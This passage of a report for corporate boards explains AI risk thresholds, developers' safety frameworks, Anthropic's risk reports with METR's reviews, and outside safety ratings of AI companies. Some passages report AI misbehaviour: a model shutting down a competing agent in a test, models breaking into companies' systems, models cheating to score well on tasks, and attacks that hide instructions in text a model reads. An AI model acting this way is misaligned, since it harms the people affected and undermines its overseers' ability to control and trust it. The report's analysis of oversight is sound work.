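2. **Risk indicator.** Testers give the model a set of simulated company networks and record the share it can take over unaided. The threshold is 30%.
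3. **Harm without safeguards.** Staff estimate that a model above 30% would attract 200 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing that much damage. This gives 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 expected attacks, 40 times the tolerance.
4. **Safeguard indicator.** To bring 0.4 down to 0.01, the safeguards may let through only 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5% of attempts. They must therefore block at least 97.5% of staged attacks.

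The new model gains control of 42% of the networks, so the safeguard rule applies. Its filters block 380 of 400 staged attacks, or 95%. That leaves 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 expected attacks, twice the tolerance, so managers hold the release. A month later, improved filters block 396 of 400, or 99%, which reduces the figure to 0.004, and the model passes. Four failures in 400 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, which would mean about 0.009 expected attacks, just under the tolerance of 0.01.

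The decision depends most on the assumed number of attempts. If criminals made 600 attempts a year instead of 200, even filters that block 99% would leave 0.012 expected attacks, more than the board accepts. A director who doubts the decision should therefore ask where the figure of 200 came from before asking for more filter tests.

Campos and colleagues also recommend a risk register, which lists each risk with the person responsible for it, the danger before and after safeguards, both indicators, and the planned next steps. Directors would need only a page of it each quarter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the same terms to developers' published policies.

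Safeguards can fail after a model has passed its tests. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test on launch day would not reveal a gap that opened later, so the staged attacks have to continue for as long as people use the model.

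### Thresholds in the developers' own frameworks

Frontier AI developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two levels: "High" requires adequate safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

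All three companies mainly use capability thresholds. Their rules for AI that speeds up AI research show how differently developers can define the same danger:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top threshold for automated AI research** | Models could replace all research staff at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | A research agent better than any human, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
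| **Who decides** | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| **Board's part** | Receives the risk report after approval, and must itself approve it in one case | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | No stated role for the board of Alphabet, the parent company |

A developer whose progress had tripled because of AI could be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's. So directors who read that two companies are both "below the threshold" can't conclude that they are in the same position.

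Anthropic's directors can't easily compare one year with the next either, because the company revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The April change specified that AI progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. The July change addressed cases where AI tools speed up research while other obstacles slow it down. If the tools double the pace and the obstacles halve it, progress continues at its old rate and the model doesn't cross the threshold, even though the company would move at half speed without AI. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is a fair reason for a revision, but a board should also ask for each new model's result under the old definition.

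### What Anthropic's directors receive

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees can read the full version of the report.

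So the directors usually learn of a decision after managers have made it. They must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its competitors already create. The trust must also approve the report in that case, which is the closest the policy comes to giving the trustees a veto over a model. But the board can change the policy without their approval, as long as it consults them first.

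The board also gets a quarterly update on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy. The trust gets regular briefings, must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and since April 2026 can demand an outside review of any risk report. It had not demanded one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, from 2023, that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, PC Gamer reports. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them.

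The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now commits to delaying in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic says it can still choose to pause in other cases.

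Anthropic's reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have expressed similar reservations. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce its decision. Google DeepMind described some of its precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them.

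Critics see the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi summarised it as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else does so first. In a later post, thezvi added that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed the loss of unilateral commitments among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Dario Amodei answered that the company needed flexibility, and pointed to costly precautions it had taken voluntarily. For example, it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

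The Mythos delay is evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but the board can't treat it as a rule, because the managers could have decided otherwise. The two remaining commitments will probably apply rarely. Several developers are close together, so a clear lead is unlikely, and Anthropic can't easily obtain strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. According to the policy, the company will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

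Anthropic's argument also has the weakness illustrated by the five developers above, each of which can say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic tries to counter this by promising to state the absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, and by requiring its board to approve such arguments. Directors could add a rule, such as requiring managers to present the cost and likely effect of a three-month delay whenever the absolute risk is high.

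### What the EU asks of boards

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, mainly by capability, including at least one level their model hasn't reached. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

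The code also divides responsibility within the company. A large developer can comply by making a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing risk management. Named executives manage the risks. At least one executive supports and monitors that work, and must not run a business activity that could create the risk, such as research. Someone else checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board or the independent body. The company's leaders must ensure that each of these functions has enough staff, money, information and computing power.

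This goes well beyond directors' duty under Delaware law to have some working system of oversight. It separates the people who build models from those who assess their risks, and gives directors a source of information other than the managers who want to release the models. But the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two boards could follow the code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

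### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, has a chapter on misalignment that makes its argument in eight claims. Some say that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Others concern the monitoring and restrictions that would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. With an argument like this, unlike a score, a director can ask which claim would fail first as models improve.

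Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, a change directors should take as a warning. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that behaviour in tests was one reason. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down one of its competitors.

METR assessed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld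 from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A board that reads only the conclusion would learn that an outside expert agreed with management. The reasoning is much less comforting because it depends on the model's limited abilities, which are no reason to trust a more capable successor. Directors can also ask managers to show what evidence of safety would remain if the next model were capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

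METR had reached a similar verdict on automated research in May. It agreed that the risk described in the February report was low, but did not think the report supported that conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had judged its models' research ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

METR had much better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible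 for most of the acceleration (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

That threshold is roughly a doubling, and METR's range extends well to either side of it. A threshold gives a clear rule only if someone has also decided how to treat an unclear measurement. Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable when the company concludes that it is, so managers can treat the threshold as not crossed when the evidence is unclear. A more cautious board could treat it as crossed whenever the top of the likely range exceeds it. This would sometimes cause unnecessary delay, but that may be better than discovering the crossing months later.

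### What independent checking needs

Assurance means that someone independent of the people who made a company's statements checks them, and it depends first on access. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the November assessment, it examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

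Giving assessors deep access can make their results harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The company can show directors the full version, so they don't face this trade-off. They can also ask METR in private which of the removed passages mattered most.

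Evaluators also need independence. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access to their models, and it would struggle to do its work without that. In the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. By November, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything, which is an improvement because readers can tell if something is missing.

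Employees also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three dispute this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

The largest gap is the lack of agreed standards. A financial auditor can check whether a company followed accounting rules that its competitors also follow. METR can say that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but no shared rule defines adequate evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step towards comparison because the pilot examined the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and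 to the public.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how much an audit can prove. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation rather than one model, and it discusses the danger of letting the audited company pay the auditor. With these levels, a director could request a specific level of assurance instead of just "an outside review", and would know how much the audit could prove.

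In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier AI developers. Such a law would make evaluators' access depend less on a company's goodwill and could apply the same conditions to every developer. It would not by itself supply the standards for rating risk. Boards could start on those now by agreeing with their evaluator, before the next risk report, on what evidence would justify a rating of "low".

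## Safety ratings that compare companies

A risk report covers one company's models, mostly in that company's own terms. Directors can't learn from it whether their company is more careful than its competitors, so several outside groups grade and compare developers. Many of them publish a composite rating, a single score or grade made by weighting and adding several indicators.

### How weights change the order

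A composite rating takes four steps. The rater chooses indicators, scores each company on every indicator, decides how much each one counts, and adds up the weighted scores. In this invented example, a rater scores two developers, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 100:

| Indicator | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks blocked | 90 | 70 |
| Severe safety repairs finished on time | 60 | 80 |
| Outside testing before release | 50 | 75 |
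| **Total with equal weights** | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| **Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%** | 76.0 | 73.0 |

With equal weights, Birch leads by more than 8 points. If the rater thinks misuse is the main danger and gives the attack tests 60% of the weight, Alder leads by 3 points. Both sets of weights are reasonable. Directors can apply their own weights if they can see the separate scores, but if the rater publishes only the total, they have to rely on the rater's priorities.

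Scoring involves similar choices. Suppose one company blocks 95% of attacks and another blocks 99%. If a rater uses these percentages as scores, the companies are 4 points apart, although the first lets through five times as many attacks.

Adding scores also lets a company offset a failure in one area with success in another. With equal weights, a company that scores 100, 100 and 0 on three indicators gets a total of 67 and ranks above one that scores 65 on all three. This is a poor rule for safety if the zero is for security, because an excellent whistleblowing policy won't stop a thief from copying the model. A rater can avoid the problem by also setting a minimum score for each indicator.

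### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI companies twice a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Summer edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how thoroughly the company and outsiders test its current models.
- **Current harms** (9): benchmark results, privacy, past incidents and military use.
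- **Safety frameworks** (4): the company's published policy on dangerous models.
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's position on regulation.

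The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the usual US scale, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

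Every domain counts equally, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer weights indicators equally within each domain, each existential safety indicator makes up about 4.2% of the total, and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies and 35 indicators, with eight reviewers.

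| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 2025 only |
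| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | Not in 2026 |

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C after its score fell by only 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four reviewers had graded a domain, one of them changing a C to a B would have moved the overall score by 0.04. The panel also changed, as two reviewers left and one joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

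Companies with the same letter grade can have different scores, because each letter covers a range. An F, for example, covers everything below 0.7. This can make the letters and the ranking disagree. Of two Chinese developers, Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud with an overall score 0.01 higher, although Alibaba Cloud has the same or a better letter grade in all six domains.

The domain grades are more informative. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing, while no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and that almost none had a fully independent review of its safety tests.

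The two new indicators cover major incidents and military use. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work for only one of the nine companies, Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. The military-use indicator therefore can't support a comparison between the companies.

The evidence collection also ended about seven weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing, in July, that their models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic received the best grade for current harms, a B−, although some of its models' break-ins had already happened. The reviewers couldn't have known about these because Anthropic hadn't found them yet.

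### What it costs to stay silent

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey. Whether a company answers is one of the ten information sharing indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence on subjects such as whistleblowing rules and outside testing. If a reviewer weights the ten indicators equally, answering alone can add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, which is small but seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud.

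Z.ai's chief executive had also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. The institute organised that statement, and endorsing it is another indicator. Even if a director agrees with the statement, signing it is weak evidence of whether a company's current models are safe.

Between the two editions, Meta began answering the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. But Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers found serious gaps in xAI's testing, so no one can tell from the published grades how much answering the survey affected either company's results.

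In its two-page summary, the institute says it hopes to counter the rewards for putting profit over safety by making companies' practices visible and comparable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, sees the growing response to the survey as a sign that companies care. It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might grade existential safety differently, though that doesn't make these reviewers' grades wrong.

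When a company gets a low grade for not disclosing information, the grade means that outsiders couldn't check its practices. If the company declined the survey, its directors can find out what those practices are by asking staff to complete it for the board alone.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer in last place, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It argued that business customers decide how to adapt these models and can add the safety controls they need.

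The objection is partly right, because a developer can't watch for misuse on computers it doesn't control. Some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, also fit models that run on the developer's own servers much better than they fit open models. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three are in the lower half of the table.

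A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, but Mistral has published neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework. Customers can remove controls from an open-weight model as well as add them, and the developer can't recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A fairer rating would measure how much harm each kind of model does in typical use, including after someone has removed its safeguards, but nobody has those figures.

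### Grading the written policy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, grades 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may". The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they belong to count equally.

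| Company | Governance | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
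| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 8% |

The order at the top depends on the weights, as it did for Alder and Birch. With equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34.25 to 33.25. If risk identification and risk analysis each counted for 30%, and risk treatment and governance each for 20%, OpenAI would lead by 32.6 to 32.1. Small differences in judgment could also change the order. Raising one criterion of average weight from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) adds about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes in OpenAI's favour would cancel Anthropic's one-point lead under equal weights.

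The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. This figure is more useful to a board than the ranking, because a competitor has already made each commitment the board's company would need to reach it. The gap between the combined score and the median is largest in governance, where the best commitments together would earn 75% and the median is 20%.

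Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or below on board-level risk oversight. OpenAI scored 90% because its board can review and reverse safety decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision. But Naver scored only 10% overall, so the board or committee is overseeing a system that commits the company to very little.

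Anthropic scored 25% on board oversight, partly because its policy didn't provide for a board risk committee. The researchers graded only what the May 2025 version of the policy promised. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and its board now has a risk committee. Scores based only on written promises will be too low for companies with good habits but vague policies, and too high for companies that break their promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document in which developers normally publish them.

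A company can also get full credit for a badly designed process, such as a risk threshold set too high to catch anything, because the criteria cover only whether a commitment exists. The researchers acknowledge both limits and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

California's SB 53 also penalizes large developers that violate their own frameworks. Precise promises improve a company's rating, but they expose it to penalties that vague promises may avoid.

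### Ratings of products and disclosure

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, rates finished chatbots on how they respond to dangerous requests, not on their developers' written policies. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps about 12,000 of the test prompts secret so developers can't train their models on them. Automated evaluators judge whether each answer is acceptable.

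The grade depends mainly on how a product's rate of unacceptable answers compares with that of a reference system built from small open models. A product is "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Very Good" if it is below half. If the reference rate were 2%, a "Good" product would give unacceptable answers to between 1% and 3% of the prompts. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1% regardless of the reference rate, which allows up to 11 unacceptable answers in 12,000.

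This is the closest thing in AI to a consumer product test, and a board can use it to compare two chatbots that answered the same prompts. But version 1.0 uses only single questions. A high grade doesn't show how the product behaves in a long conversation, after a skilled attack on its safeguards, or when it acts on a computer without supervision. The grade also doesn't cover the company's security or the models it uses only internally.

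Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that compares the safety of AI models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on two of them. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The other measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in text it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single grade for Google would not describe either model accurately, because it would average one of the worst results with the best one.

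Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model had the worst result on hidden instructions, at 94.3%. Still, directors who rely on the tracker should know that Zico Kolter, who helps to run it as Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, one of the developers it rates.

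The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a developer publishes specific information, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the model. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14.

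The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier AI developers are disclosing less, and that independent tests don't always confirm the results developers report.

A high transparency score doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer could earn points by accurately describing a dangerous one. Disclosure still helps a board by giving other raters more information to assess. The less companies publish, the more an index like the Future of Life Institute's has to grade them on missing information instead of their conduct.

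### Do the raters agree?

Investors have relied for decades on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. As with AI safety ratings, outsiders produce them by combining many indicators of something they can't observe directly. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared the ratings of six leading ESG agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings is above 0.9.

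To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and separated three sources of disagreement. Agencies differ in scope when one includes a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in weight when they give the same subject different importance, and in measurement when they judge the same subject with different indicators. For example, one agency may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits workers bring. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

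Differences in weights explained very little of the disagreement between real agencies, although changing the weights is the easiest way to reverse a ranking in theory. A director who wants to know why two ratings conflict should look first at how each rater measured the subject.

Organizations that rate AI companies also measure the same subjects differently. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wide range of external testers. SaferAI gave all 12 companies, including OpenAI, 0% on commitment to letting outside evaluators report without interference. These results can both be true because a company can invite many testers and still control what they publish.

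The two raters' governance scores also differ. SaferAI gave xAI 16% and Google DeepMind 12%, while the institute's reviewers gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C−. SaferAI looked for roles and procedures in the safety framework, and the institute looked at legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. The scores differ partly because the raters assessed different things, but a board that saw only the word "governance" would think they had contradicted each other.

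The overall rankings agree better. SaferAI and the institute both rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI ranks these five in the same order as the institute's Summer 2026 edition, except that it places Meta just above Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The correlation with the Winter 2025 edition, which is closer in time to the policies that SaferAI graded, is 0.7. The first figure is near the level of credit ratings and the second is near the top of the range for ESG ratings, so five companies are too few to show which of the two safety ratings resemble more in their agreement.

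The raters aren't fully independent of one another either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the grading. Most raters also read the same public documents, so they could all be wrong in the same way. The main credit rating agencies made this kind of shared mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

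Credit raters can at least learn from such mistakes, because they eventually find out whether a borrower repays. AI safety raters have no comparable way to check their ratings of disaster risk, so nobody can show whether companies with a C+ cause fewer disasters than companies with a D.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to score it well in every category. The same could happen with AI ratings, since reviewers know which company they are grading. A rater could test for this by giving some reviewers the evidence with company names removed, although experts would probably recognise Anthropic or xAI from their policies.

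### What directors can infer from a rank

A wide gap that persists across raters and editions is reasonable evidence that companies' safety practices differ. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of Meta and xAI in both editions of the AI Safety Index and in SaferAI's scores. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is less certain, because it was large in the index but absent from SaferAI's ratings. Directors should ignore gaps of a few hundredths of a point and check any change in a letter grade against the underlying score.

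A company can rank first without being safe. The top company in the index has a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. A better grade also doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because the ratings mostly assess precautions, and more capable models need stronger ones. A careless developer whose models are a year behind could pose less risk of catastrophe than a fairly careful one at the frontier. Directors also can't use a rank to decide whether delaying a release is worthwhile, because a rank only puts companies in order.

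The reasons behind a grade are often more useful to a board than the grade itself. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisers, that Google DeepMind clarify who can halt a release, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Directors can ask managers to accept each recommendation or explain in writing why it is wrong. They can also ask what evidence managers have that the raters did not see, and whether it would raise or lower the grade.

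## Measuring benefit to society

Safety ratings mostly cover precautions against harm. A developer that has promised to benefit the public also has to show its directors what good it does. The directors need this information for safety decisions too, because delaying a model delays any good it would do.

### From spending to effect

Company reports on benefit mix four kinds of figure, which form a chain:

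1. **Money spent**, such as grants and computing costs. An AI company's charitable pledge belongs here.
2. **Services delivered**, such as the number of users or questions answered.
3. **Changes in people's lives**, such as better health or higher pay.
4. **Caused effect**, the part of those changes that would not have happened without the company's action.

Estimating a caused effect requires a counterfactual, usually a group of similar people who went without the service.

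A good result at one stage can reveal little about the next, as a medical tool in Kenya shows. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which an AI model checks clinicians' notes during a visit. When it detects a serious problem, it shows a red warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers, most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, calculated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they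 weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A randomised trial then followed patients for 14 days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate moved slightly in the tool's favour but was still compatible with no effect.

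| Link in the chain | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Money spent | $0.04 per patient for the AI model |
| Services delivered | 4,693 patients in the analysis, with better notes |
| Changes in people's lives | No treatment failure for 97.8% of these patients |
| Caused effect | About 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a likely range from 13 fewer to 1 more |

Among patients treated with AI's help, 97.8% had no treatment failure, compared with 98.0% of those treated without it. A company could truthfully announce the first figure in a press release and leave out the second.

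The tool may still be worth having. The model costs $40 per 1,000 patients, so if it does prevent five failures among them, it costs $8 per failure prevented. This excludes the cost of building and running the rest of the system. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out a benefit of that size.

OpenAI's own contribution is harder to establish. The first study used its GPT-4o model, but Penda designed the tool so that it could easily switch to another. The relevant comparison for OpenAI's board is therefore with the same clinic using a competitor's model, which neither study tested.

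In software, gains also shrink between writing code and completing a project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found developers produced 30% more code with AI, with no statistically significant rise in completed software. The average time colleagues took to review a change grew from about 7 days to more than 10.

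### What would make people give up AI for a month?

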